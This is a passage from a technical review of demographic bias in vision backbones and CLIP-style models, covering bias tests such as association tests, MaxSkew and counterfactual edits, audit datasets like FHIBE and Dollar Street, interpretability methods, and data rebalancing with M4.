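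The pattern was the same for 22 other backbones that the team pretrained with different methods and data, and it appeared even with a backbone whose weights were random. These race gaps can therefore occur without pretraining, and switching to another backbone is unlikely to remove them. The gaps could come from the images, the labels, the mix of patients or how each head learned from them. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

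The gaps that Glocker and colleagues found also appeared in AUC, so the shared threshold does not fully explain them. The larger study did not include their proprietary backbone, which may have had a problem that the public backbones lack.

#### Does encoding a patient's group lead to unequal errors?

A backbone can encode a patient's sex, age or race without the classifier using that information. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that the models' features revealed more about patients' demographics than radiologists could tell from the same kind of image. The models also underdiagnosed marginalised groups, especially Black women, more often than radiologists did. These findings do not prove that the encoded demographic information caused the underdiagnosis.

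Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested the cause more directly. They edited the features to remove the information that a linear classifier could use to identify sex, race or age, then trained new heads on what remained. This reduced the gaps between age groups in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model calls ill patients healthy. So for age, something in the frozen features seems to contribute to the unequal errors.

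How strongly a model encodes patient attributes is a poor predictor of its fairness. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) added different small trainable modules to one frozen chest X-ray backbone, RAD-DINO. Neither higher accuracy nor stronger encoding of these attributes reliably predicted which versions performed evenly across patient groups.

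#### Pathology

Pathology models, which diagnose disease from tissue images, give one sign that a better backbone can reduce bias. *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models* (Vaidya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that standard systems performed differently across demographic groups. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing bias in pathology AI*, larger pretrained models reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. A later Harvard Medical School study of several major pathology models still found unequal performance by patients' self-reported gender, race and age.

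### When the choice of backbone matters

The choice of backbone matters most in zero-shot use, where the backbone's similarities determine the output. It can also matter a great deal in full fine-tuning if the new dataset is small and contains a shortcut, because the backbone affects whether the classifier learns that shortcut. With a large and balanced dataset, the choice is likely to matter less.

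When a small classifier head is trained on a frozen backbone, the backbone's effect on bias depends on which bias is measured. In chest X-ray classification, changing the backbone's features altered the gaps between age groups, but false positive rates differed by race whichever backbone was used. The case for ignoring the choice of backbone is strongest when a language model generates the output, but that case rests mainly on one study of ten similar backbones.

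Outside zero-shot use, a bias score for the backbone alone is too unreliable to guide the choice of backbone. A team can instead train the same head on each candidate backbone's features and compare the resulting classifiers group by group. This takes little computation when the backbones stay frozen.

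## How is a backbone tested for biases that are already suspected?

A bias score can show whether a backbone has a particular bias that a team suspects, even though it may be a poor guide to choosing between backbones. Some tests need only the backbone's features, while others need a text encoder, a classifier built on the features, or edited pictures.

### The association test

The image embedding association test measures whether a backbone places pictures of one group closer to some idea than it places pictures of another group (an "embedding" is a list of features). Steed and Caliskan adapted it from a psychological test that times how quickly people match words or pictures. Several scores in earlier sections come from versions of the image test.

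The tester needs four sets of pictures: two groups of people, X and Y, and two attributes, A and B. X and Y might be men and women, with A showing careers and B showing family life. The test compares feature lists by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each picture w in X or Y gets a score:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

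The effect size then compares the two groups:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across X and Y

Here is an invented example with three pictures per group.

| Picture | Similarity to career pictures | Similarity to family pictures | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Man 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Man 3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Woman 1 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
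| Woman 2 | 0.36 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Woman 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −0.05 |

The men average 0.05 and the women −0.01, a difference of 0.06. The standard deviation of the six scores is 0.046, so d is 1.3. By convention, a d above 0.8 is a large effect.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. The tester pools the six pictures and divides them into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. Two of these divisions, the real one and the one that swaps Man 3 with Woman 1, give a difference of at least 0.06. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so even this large effect is weak evidence. With three pictures per group, the p-value cannot fall below 1/20, or 0.05.

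In eight of Steed and Caliskan's 15 tests, at least one of their two models showed a significant human-like bias. On the men-and-career test, the models scored 0.62 and 0.74. But several tests used fewer than ten pictures per group, and the choice of pictures can reverse the result. With six pictures per group, one of the models, iGPT, scored a non-significant −0.62 for associating White people, rather than Black people, with pleasant things. With a different set of 40 pictures per group, it scored a highly significant +1.16. A small test that finds no significant bias is therefore little evidence that a backbone is unbiased.

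The permutation test accounts well for chance. When Steed and Caliskan randomly divided their flower and insect test pictures 1,000 times, 1.2% of the results were significant at the 1% level, close to the expected 1%. The test does not account for accidental differences between the sets, such as brightness, which is probably why Sirotkin and colleagues found "biases" in networks with random weights. Running the same pictures through an untrained network is an easy way to detect this problem.

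Another check uses a harmless comparison with a known answer. Most people find flowers more pleasant than insects, so a model with human-like associations should link flowers more strongly with pleasantness. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) reports the opposite association in four of six models, two of them with scores below −1. This is a reason to distrust those models' scores for people as well. On a test of light and dark skin, two models trained on the same images scored −1.09 and +1.14. The link between men and careers looks more reliable because all six models showed it, but they were all tested on the same pictures, which could have caused a shared error.

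The check has worked better for models trained with captions. Ghate and colleagues report that these models associate musical instruments with pleasantness more strongly than they do weapons, with an average effect size of 1.49. People's answers show the same association.

Testers also have to choose which layer's features to use. In one model that Sirotkin and colleagues studied, two neighbouring layers gave almost identical ImageNet accuracy, but the total strength of their biases differed by 9%. The sensible choice is the layer that the product will use.

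With CLIP, the association test can use words in place of some pictures. Girrbach and colleagues describe an earlier study that used photographs of people who had stated their own race. Every model it tested placed White people closer than people of other races to words such as "we" and "our". Researchers still use the test, now often on models that generate pictures or video. *I-CARE* (2026) uses it to see how removing a concept from an image generator changes the generator's other associations. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) extends it to video and compares its scores with people's ratings of how pleasant pictures are.

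### Tests based on search

Same-group similarity search also works on features alone. It comes from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022), a set of three standard tests from Meta. The tester takes a picture of a face and finds the most similar faces in a second collection. The score, precision at K, is the share of the K closest faces that have the same gender label as the original. If eight of the ten faces closest to a woman's picture also show women, precision at 10 is 0.8.

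Goyal and colleagues searched about 24,000 faces using about 3,000 faces from another collection. For a network trained on ImageNet labels, precision was about 25 points lower for women than for men. For a network of the same design trained without labels on a billion Instagram pictures, precision was about 95% for men and for lighter-skinned women, but about 10 points lower for darker-skinned women.

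The test shows whether a backbone represents some groups less clearly than others, without requiring a trained gender classifier. But backbones score higher on it when they sort people by gender. If the collection has equal numbers of women and men, a backbone that ignored gender would score about 50% for every group. It would have no gap between groups but would still look worse than the Instagram network, even though many products have no use for gender.

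MaxSkew tests the results of a search, such as the pictures that CLIP ranks closest to the word "engineer". It compares each group's share of the first k results with the share it should have:

MaxSkew at k = the largest value, over all groups, of ln(group's share of the first k results ÷ group's desired share)

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and 70 of the first 100 results for "engineer" show men. The skew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for women. MaxSkew is the larger of the two, 0.34. An even split would give 0.

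The tester has to choose the desired share, which could be an equal share, the group's share of the collection or its share of real engineers. The same results can look biased or fair depending on this choice. Results for small k are also noisy. An unbiased search that drew ten pictures at random from this collection would still return seven or more of one gender about a third of the time.

Because MaxSkew keeps only the largest skew, it can also miss exclusion. If one of ten equally common groups vanishes from the results and the other nine share its places equally, each of the nine rises from 10% to 11.1%. MaxSkew is then only 0.11, less than a third of the score in the "engineer" example. Reporting the smallest skew as well would reveal the exclusion.

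### Tests that use a classifier

The other two tests in the Fairness Indicators set need a model that outputs labels. If a backbone has no classifier, the tester first trains one on part of ImageNet. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone in this step, while some later users kept it frozen. The classifier then labels test pictures that were not in its training data.

#### Harmful labels on people

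One test measures how often a model assigns harmful labels to pictures of people. In the original version, "face" and "people" count as correct, while "prison" and the names of animals such as apes, pigs and rats count as harmful. The tester takes the model's five most likely labels for each picture and drops any with a confidence below a threshold such as 10%. The tester then reports, for each group of people, the percentage of pictures that still have at least one harmful label. Raising the threshold removes harmful labels, but it also removes correct ones.

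The first results depended on the type of picture tested. On close-ups of faces, networks trained without labels assigned the fewest harmful labels. On people cropped from everyday photographs, networks trained on Instagram were among those that assigned the most, including the one trained without labels. A network that passes a test on portraits could therefore fail on the pictures a product will receive.

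The test may have become too easy for today's leading backbones. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes the predecessor of DINOv3, reports harmful labels on at most 0.2% of pictures in any group. The only two cases had backgrounds that looked like prison bars. An older Meta model, SEERv2, produced no harmful labels. The test does not cover labels outside its list, such as stereotyped occupations.

#### Household objects around the world

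The other test measures how well a classifier recognises objects in Dollar Street's photographs of homes. An answer counts as correct if the object's name is among the classifier's five most likely guesses. Pictures from the same home tend to look alike, so testers average the results within each household first, then across the households in each income group or region. Otherwise, a few homes with many pictures could dominate the score.

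In 2022, Goyal and colleagues found gaps of about 25 points between the poorest and richest groups and 20 points between Africa and Europe. Networks trained on Instagram pictures did better in every group than one trained on ImageNet labels. Meta still uses this test, including for the fairness results in the DINOv3 report.

| Accuracy (%) | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Europe |
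|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 90.7 |

Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3's score drops 23% from the highest to the lowest income group. They put the gap between Europe and Africa at over 14%, compared with over 17% for DINOv2, but the 14% seems to be in percentage points, while the 17% is relative to Europe's score. The relative gaps are 15.4% for DINOv3 and 17.5% for DINOv2, so the improvement is smaller than it first appears. The text of *DINOv2* also gives larger gaps (25.7% by region and 31.7% by income) than its table supports (17.5% and 25.5%), so it is safer to compare the group scores directly.

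The income gap has narrowed in absolute terms but widened in relative terms. It fell from 26.9 points with SEERv2 to 21.3 with DINOv3. But SEERv2 made 3.0 times as many errors on the poorest homes as on the richest, and DINOv3 makes 3.3 times as many, because errors fell everywhere but proportionally more in rich homes.

The test cannot fully separate region from income. In Dollar Street, 37 of the 63 African households are in the low-income group, compared with none of the 34 European households, so part of the gap between Africa and Europe is probably due to income. The classifier is also trained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, so the size of the gap does not depend only on the backbone. Comparing backbones is still reasonable if each gets the same classifier training.

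DINOv2's fairness analysis covered both objects and people, but DINOv3's covers only objects, so it doesn't show whether DINOv3 treats pictures of people differently depending on their gender, age or skin tone.

### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test changes one thing in a picture and checks whether the prediction changes. If f is the model's score for a label, the average effect of the change is

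effect = average of [f(changed picture) − f(original picture)]

Increases and decreases can cancel out in this average, so it helps to count them separately. Suppose a tester edits 100 pictures of men to show women. If 12 pictures gain the label "nurse" and 2 lose it, 14 predictions have changed, but the net shift towards "nurse" is only 10.

The simplest change is to paste something onto the picture, as Salman and colleagues did with yellow squares and Juodelyte and colleagues did with small tags on medical scans. This takes little effort and requires no access to the model's features, but it needs a control, such as a backbone that never learned the bias, because the pasted object also hides part of the picture.

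A tester can also mask part of an image to see how it affects the model's output. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) had CLIP classify pictures as indoor or outdoor, with and without the person masked. Masking the person made CLIP more accurate on indoor scenes and less accurate on outdoor ones. CLIP therefore seems to associate people with outdoor scenes, and the effect was strongest for people of African ancestry. Comparing CLIP's answers across groups without masking could not show this, because the groups' pictures may also have different backgrounds.

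Changing a person's apparent gender is harder, but Brinkmann and colleagues automated it for ImageNet. Software captioned each picture and swapped the gendered words, for example changing "man" to "woman". Another model then located the man, and an image generator replaced him with a woman. They used the resulting 159,393 pictures for training, but the same method can create pairs for testing.

The main weakness is that the generator may change more than gender. If it has learned stereotypes, it might also add make-up, lengthen the hair or replace a uniform. Its pictures may also have a slightly artificial texture that affects the prediction. A useful control is to have the generator replace the man with a different man. If predictions change almost as often as when it replaces him with a woman, most of the effect comes from the editing rather than the change in gender.

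Counterfactual tests give better evidence of causation than the other tests here, but only for the specific change the tester made. A model that ignores a hat pasted into an image may still react to a headscarf, and the tester will only discover this if they think to try one.

### Where the test pictures come from

All of these tests depend on their pictures and group labels. The table describes five widely used collections. Much of the information on consent comes from Xiang and colleagues, who compared their own collection, FHIBE, with 27 others.

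| Collection | Contents | Consent | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | About 16,000 pictures from 289 homes in 54 countries | Documented, but AI development was not a stated purpose | Location and household income |
| GeoDE | 61,940 pictures of objects from different world regions | Less of an issue, since it does not feature people | World region |
| FACET (Meta, 2023) | 31,702 pictures of people | None from the people pictured | Annotators' perceptions |
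| Casual Conversations (Meta), first version | 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities | Paid participants | Participants gave age and gender; annotators judged skin tone |
| FHIBE (Sony, 2025) | 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas | Detailed consent, with a right to withdraw | Mostly the participants' own answers |

Each collection has gaps in its coverage. About half of FACET's pictures come from Europe and only 2.8% from Africa. A second version of Casual Conversations added people from Asia and Latin America but has none from Africa or Europe. Both versions mostly show the head and shoulders of someone facing the camera, so they are of little use for testing how a model handles people who are further away or partly hidden.

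Sony AI built FHIBE to fix several of these problems. Participants sent in pictures of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures where it can. Software painted over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and people then checked every picture. Nearly 45% of the pictures come from Africa.

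This approach is expensive. Sony collected 28,703 pictures to get the final 10,318, at about $10.75 each, plus around $450,000 in fixed costs. GeoDE, which avoids the legal and privacy work that pictures of people require, cost $1.08 per picture, not counting the researchers' time.

#### What FHIBE has found

Xiang and colleagues first tested models built for eight specific tasks, such as finding faces or outlining people. The models more often did best on people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry, and more often did worst on people who were over 50, had darker skin or were of African ancestry. There were many exceptions. For example, one face detector did worst on lighter-skinned men of African ancestry, and another did worst on men of European ancestry with medium-toned skin.

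FHIBE also records details such as hairstyle, pose and lighting, which can help explain a gap between groups. Face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to their more varied hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting more pictures of women.

The same details helped explain why two collections gave opposite results. Models that locate people in pictures did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but on lighter-skinned people in FACET. For one of these models, the FHIBE gap disappeared among pictures where most of the body was visible, so the gap seems to come mainly from pictures where part of the person is hidden. An audit using only one collection could have blamed skin tone and wrongly predicted the direction of the bias in the other.

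In zero-shot tests, CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. It often got gender wrong for people whose hairstyles did not fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. It also linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes, though this could partly reflect where their pictures were taken. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, gave more toxic replies about people of African or Asian ancestry when asked leading questions, such as what crime someone had committed.

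Dividing the people in FHIBE by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, but the median group has nine pictures, too few for a reliable error rate. Its pictures are also less varied than those from the web, with people usually close to the camera and in the centre. Models did better on FHIBE than on web collections in many tasks, so error rates measured on it may be lower than those in real use.

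The table below compares the tests.

| Test | Access required | Bias it can detect | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association test | Features | One group's pictures lie closer to a stereotype | Accidental differences between small picture sets, such as brightness |
| Same-group search | Features | Less distinct features for some groups | Rewards sorting people by gender, even when a product does not need it |
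| MaxSkew | Search results | One group is overrepresented in the top results | A small group can vanish with little effect on the score |
| Harmful labels | Classifier built on the backbone | Offensive labels on pictures of people | Any harmful label that is not on the list |
| Household objects | Classifier built on the backbone | Lower accuracy for some incomes or regions | Mixes income with region, and the backbone's bias with the classifier's |
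| Counterfactual test | Predictions and editable pictures | One cue changes the prediction | Side effects of editing, and cues nobody thought to change |

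## How are unsuspected biases found, and how far can an audit be trusted?

For all the tests described so far, someone has to suspect a particular bias first and think of comparing women with men, say, or pasting a yellow square onto a picture of a dog. Other methods look for patterns that nobody has listed in advance. They mostly produce leads, which a person still has to interpret and check.

### Grouping a classifier's errors

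If an auditor has a finished classifier and labelled test images, software can look for groups of similar images on which the classifier does badly. *Domino* (2022) describes an influential version that uses CLIP to turn each image into features, then groups images that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in similar ways. The software can also use CLIP's text encoder to find the phrase closest to each group.

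A group of images is only useful if someone describes it correctly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a carmaker whose system seems to miss stop signs in snow. If snow isn't the real cause, the carmaker wastes the money it spends collecting snowy pictures.

The team gave 15 people groups of COCO pictures in which a network often missed an object. Each person wrote down what kind of picture they thought the network handled badly, which produced 180 descriptions. For each one, the team found up to 40 pictures that fitted it, including pictures the network had got right, and calculated

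gap = accuracy on typical pictures of the object − accuracy on pictures that fit the description

A description counted as correct if the gap was larger than a set threshold, such as 20 points.

People gave correct descriptions more often when they saw groups from Domino or a similar tool than when they saw a random selection of errors. But groups whose pictures clearly had something in common were no more likely to lead to a correct description. For example, a network that missed twenty buses photographed at night may have recognized hundreds of others at night, so darkness may not explain the errors. People also often described the same group differently. An auditor should therefore have at least two people describe each group, then test their descriptions on other pictures.

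Software can write the descriptions instead, but *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that the outside model that writes them may itself be inaccurate or biased. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds a check by having a language model propose patterns of failure and a second model look for them in the images. It also notes that most benchmarks for these tools, such as Waterbirds, use artificial correlations that are simpler than real failures.

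### Searching without correct answers

Error grouping doesn't work for a search such as "person", which has no wrong answers if every picture shows one. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, compare the top results with the whole collection instead. One model captions every picture, and another extracts the objects and descriptions that the captions mention. For each of these, the software calculates

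shift = share of the top results that mention it − share of all pictures that mention it

The team searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for "person", then repeated the search on a second collection, UTKFace. The table shows some of the shifts in percentage points.

| Model | Description | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2 | Asian woman | +18.7 | +16.8 |
| AIMv2 | Asian man | +16.9 | +11.9 |
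| AIMv2 | Smiling | +12.3 | +6.0 |
| AIMv2 | Young girl | −7.3 | −5.1 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | Smiling | −8.7 | +2.0 |

Of the 15 large shifts that the team could check on both collections, 14 went in the same direction in both. Repeating the search on a second collection matters because the software checks so many descriptions that some will shift by chance.

The captioning model can also make mistakes. If it mentions smiles in a share α of smiling faces and a share β of the others, then on average

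measured shift = (α − β) × true shift

With α at 60% and β at 10%, a true shift of 20 points appears as 10. The direction is still right, and Parent and colleagues conclude that a biased captioner is good enough. However, the formula assumes that α and β are the same in the top results as in the whole collection. If the captioner mentions smiles more readily for women, and the top results contain a larger share of women than the collection does, smiling will seem overrepresented even when it isn't. The auditor should look at a sample of the pictures before reporting a shift.

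### Splitting features into readable parts

Single features are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the feature list v as a longer list z, in which most entries are zero for any one picture. It then tries to rebuild v from z. In simplified form, training minimises

loss = (difference between v and its rebuilt copy)² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

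where λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable thing. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to CLIP and DINOv2. An auditor can look at the pictures that activate an entry most, guess what it represents, and change it to see whether the predictions change.

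Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to locate a bias they already suspect. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained one on face pictures without group labels, but needed labels to find the entries linked to gender. They looked for entries that were active in at least 90% of the pictures of one gender but in fewer than 90% of the other. Switching off the strongest ones lowered CLIP's MaxSkew on searches for occupations from 0.34 to 0.22, which is evidence that those entries affect the results, but made no difference to searches for activities. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also starts from a known cue and selects the entries that are more active when it is present.

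Girrbach and colleagues used the method for a more open search of LAION-400M. They trained sparse autoencoders on software-written descriptions of about 200 million people in the pictures, then scored how strongly each topic went with each combination of gender and race:

score = ln[P(group and topic) ÷ (P(group) × P(topic))]

A topic scores 0.69 if it appears with a group twice as often as expected by chance. The highest-scoring topics included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, markets for Southeast Asian women, and flowers and pregnancy for White women. The team chose the groups but did not have to guess which stereotypes to look for. Some of these links may come from the model that wrote the descriptions, and an auditor would still have to test whether CLIP learned them.

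*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates more of the search. It maps how concepts inside a vision transformer influence one another, then flags concepts that the model uses to recognise a class but that rarely appear with it in unbiased pictures. In a model trained on ImageNet, it found spurious correlations for freight cars and hummingbirds. This comparison needs a reasonably unbiased set of pictures, which may be hard to find.

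### Locating bias in attention heads

Attention heads in a vision transformer combine information from different patches of a picture. The final features are the sum of the outputs of these heads and other components, so a researcher can examine each head separately. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* for a CLIP model with 384 heads, which they used to identify people's occupations in 25,416 FACET pictures.

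They selected four heads whose output for an occupation lay close to words for one gender. They then replaced each head's output with its average over all pictures, so it no longer responded to individual pictures. They measured bias with Cramér's V. Among people with the same true occupation, it is 0 if the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender and 1 if the two are completely linked.

| | Original model | Four heads neutralised |
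|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V for gender | 0.381 | 0.362 |
| Female doctors labelled "nurse" | 78.2% | 55.3% |
| Male doctors labelled "nurse" | 39.4% | 36.7% |
| Female doctors labelled "doctor" | 13.4% | 29.6% |

One head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement among doctors. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, and overall gender bias fell by only 5%, so most of the bias must come from elsewhere in the network.

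Neutralising randomly chosen heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average. The comparison somewhat favours the selected heads, because Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that lowered V most without reducing accuracy. They chose it using the same pictures on which they reported the result. An auditor could avoid this by selecting heads on half of the pictures and testing them on the other half.

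The method hardly worked for age. Neutralising three heads lowered V from 0.224 to 0.222 and slightly increased age bias among guards. Age bias may be spread over many parts of the network, or the method may be bad at finding it.

Both searches started from gender and age, but the team also matched each head to the phrases that best explained its output. The phrases came from a list of about 3,500, most of them general visual descriptions, so an auditor could read through the matches for anything surprising.

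### Traces of cameras and image processing

Some cues are invisible to people looking at the pictures. In 2025, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that many backbones record how a picture was taken and processed. They trained linear probes on 47 frozen backbones to predict details such as the amount of JPEG compression. Probes on some caption-trained backbones predicted compression, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy.

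The team also tried to identify the type of camera that took each picture. They covered the central 90% of the picture, which left too little for the backbones to recognise its subject. With most caption-trained backbones, the probe could still distinguish smartphone pictures from others more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Backbones trained without labels or captions generally encoded less information about the camera type.

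These traces do little harm if they are unrelated to the labels. When the team compressed all the reference pictures one way and the test picture another, accuracy usually fell only slightly. The traces distort the results more when processing is correlated with the label. Four of one picture's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the right class when every picture had the same compression. That rose to eight when only pictures of the right class shared the picture's compression, and fell to two when only pictures of the wrong classes did.

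Cameras have a similar effect. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes with a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each picture to search for its match from the other camera. One backbone that was almost always right fell below 85% accuracy when the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. A factory that photographs faulty parts with one phone and good parts with another could therefore train a classifier that relies partly on which phone took the picture.

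*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to the pretraining data. In Re-LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. To test the cause, the team recompressed ImageNet so that each class had its own typical JPEG setting, and varied how often pictures received their class's setting. Networks trained with a stronger link between class and setting were more easily misled by compression. These networks also encoded more information about resizing and camera make, which the team had not changed. Networks trained with no link could barely detect compression.

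An auditor can test for this by saving the same pictures at several compression levels and comparing the predictions. The auditor can also check whether camera models or file formats differ between classes or between groups of people. If pictures of poorer homes come mostly from cheaper phones, differences between cameras could partly explain an accuracy gap by income.

### How much depends on the test pictures

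An audit can also mislead us about a bias that everyone suspects. *From Global to Local* compares the gender bias of 29 CLIP models on a whole collection of pictures of people with their bias on five clusters of similar pictures within it. It measures bias by how unequally a model finds the right captions for pictures of women and of men. The table shows how well the models' bias ranking on the whole collection matches their ranking on each cluster.

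| Pictures | Rank correlation with overall gender bias |
|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 |
| Music | 0.29 |
| Walking | 0.16 |
| Sports | −0.01 |
| Guitars | −0.12 |

Only the correlation for watermarked pictures was statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars.

Chance probably explains part of this, since a group could contain as few as 100 pictures. With 50 of each gender and a 60% success rate, the measured gap could easily be off by almost 20 points. The rankings therefore don't prove that this model has a special problem with guitarists, but they show that an overall score is a poor guide to any particular kind of picture. A company that sorts concert photographs should test on concert photographs, and use enough of them to tell a real gap from noise.

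### Backgrounds that affect the score

In most image collections, women and men also appear in different surroundings. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four popular benchmarks, including FACET. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the person blacked out, accuracy from the background alone was 58% to 66%.

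To find out whether this affects bias scores, the team made small changes to the images that left the person's apparent gender intact. Slightly blurring the background changed the MaxSkew of CLIP-type models by up to 43%, though the typical change across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was about 12%. A stronger blur changed it by up to 51%. Covering a tenth of the objects changed scores by 3% to 22%. A slight change in brightness, which is only weakly related to gender in most of the benchmarks, changed them by less than 3%.

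For chatbots that answer questions about pictures, the slight blur changed bias scores by up to 175%. Percentages this large can be misleading because some of the original scores were close to zero, although the team left out the smallest. The ranking of the models also changed, with one chatbot going from least to second most biased on FACET when the team covered some objects.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks often measure how a model responds to a person's surroundings rather than to gender. This matters most when looking for the cause of a bias. If a search for "nurse" returns mostly women because of the hospital backgrounds in their pictures, the score still correctly describes the results. But a correction aimed at how the model handles faces or bodies would miss the problem, and the score might not hold in a product whose pictures have other backgrounds.

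The team recommends reporting a bias score together with how much it moves under such changes. It suggests that a model with a bias of 0.05 that moves by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 that moves by 50%. This example is not convincing, since a 50% increase would bring the second model only to 0.045, still below the first model's 0.05. It is more useful to report each model's range of scores and call one model less biased only if the ranges don't overlap.

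### When annotators disagree

Unreliable group labels can distort an audit too. For perceived race in LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues found an agreement of 0.654 between two people and 0.638 between them and the classifier. The scale is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the annotators used the eight possible labels about equally often, they would agree on 12.5% of pictures by chance, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean that they agreed on about 70%. Human agreement would then be a low standard for a classifier to match, because even careful people would disagree on the other 30%.

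Annotators often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. Agreement may be even lower on ordinary web pictures, because the team used the classifier's labels to choose the sample.

Random mistakes in group labels make an accuracy gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large and annotators put 15% of each in the other. A true gap of 20 points would then be measured as 14. Mistakes that follow a pattern can create a gap where none exists. For instance, if annotators tend to label people in dim light as Black, a classifier that is less accurate in dim light will seem less accurate for Black people.

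The best remedy is to use labels that the people pictured gave themselves, as FHIBE mostly does. Where none exist, an auditor can have several annotators label the pictures, calculate the gap with each annotator's labels, and trust it more if it appears every time. Keeping only the pictures on which all annotators agree is less safe, because it removes people whose appearance doesn't fit a stereotype, and the classifier may perform differently on them.

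## Can the bias be removed by changing the pretraining data?

The match between skewed captions and skewed models in LAION-400M was only a correlation. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested for a cause using a different dataset, Google's WebLI. They trained over 150 CLIP models, each on a billion English image–text pairs, and varied whether and when the models saw gender-balanced data. Balancing reduced both gender biases they measured, so the data must have caused at least part of each.

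### Two gender biases

Representation bias is a tendency to assume one group by default. A picture of a mushroom gives no reason to prefer "man" to "woman", so a neutral model should give each word half the probability on average over many such pictures.

representation bias = the largest value, over all groups, of |target share − average probability given to the group|

A model that gives "man" 85% on average, with a target of 50%, has a representation bias of 35 points.

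Association bias ties a group to something else, such as an occupation:

association bias = the largest value, over all groups and occupations, of |average probability of the occupation for the group − average for everyone else|

If a model gives "nurse" an average probability of 30% for pictures of women and 10% for pictures of men, and no other occupation has a larger gap, its association bias is 20 points. Both formulas also work for a dataset, with shares of pictures in place of probabilities. A dataset can have one bias without the other: for example, it could show equal numbers of women and men but only female nurses.

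### How M4 rebalances the data

The team's algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives each image–text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. Let s be 1 if the picture shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, and let y be 1 if the person is an engineer. Women make up half of the kept pictures if

average of q × (s − 0.5) = 0

and half of the kept engineers if

average of q × (s − 0.5) × y = 0

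Many sets of weights satisfy both conditions. M4 picks the set whose weights are closest to a chosen overall rate, which keeps them as equal as the conditions allow. An invented example has 500 pictures, each showing one person.

| | Pictures | Weight | Kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female engineers | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Male engineers | 60 | 0.33 | 20 |
| Other women | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Other men | 240 | 0.75 | 180 |

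At the start, women make up 40% of the collection, 10 points short of the target. Engineers make up 10% of the women and 20% of the men, an association of 10 points. After weighting, both biases are zero and 400 pictures remain, the most that can remain under these conditions. The model still trains on only 20 pictures of female engineers. M4 removes pictures and cannot add variety, so it suits spurious correlations better than underrepresentation.

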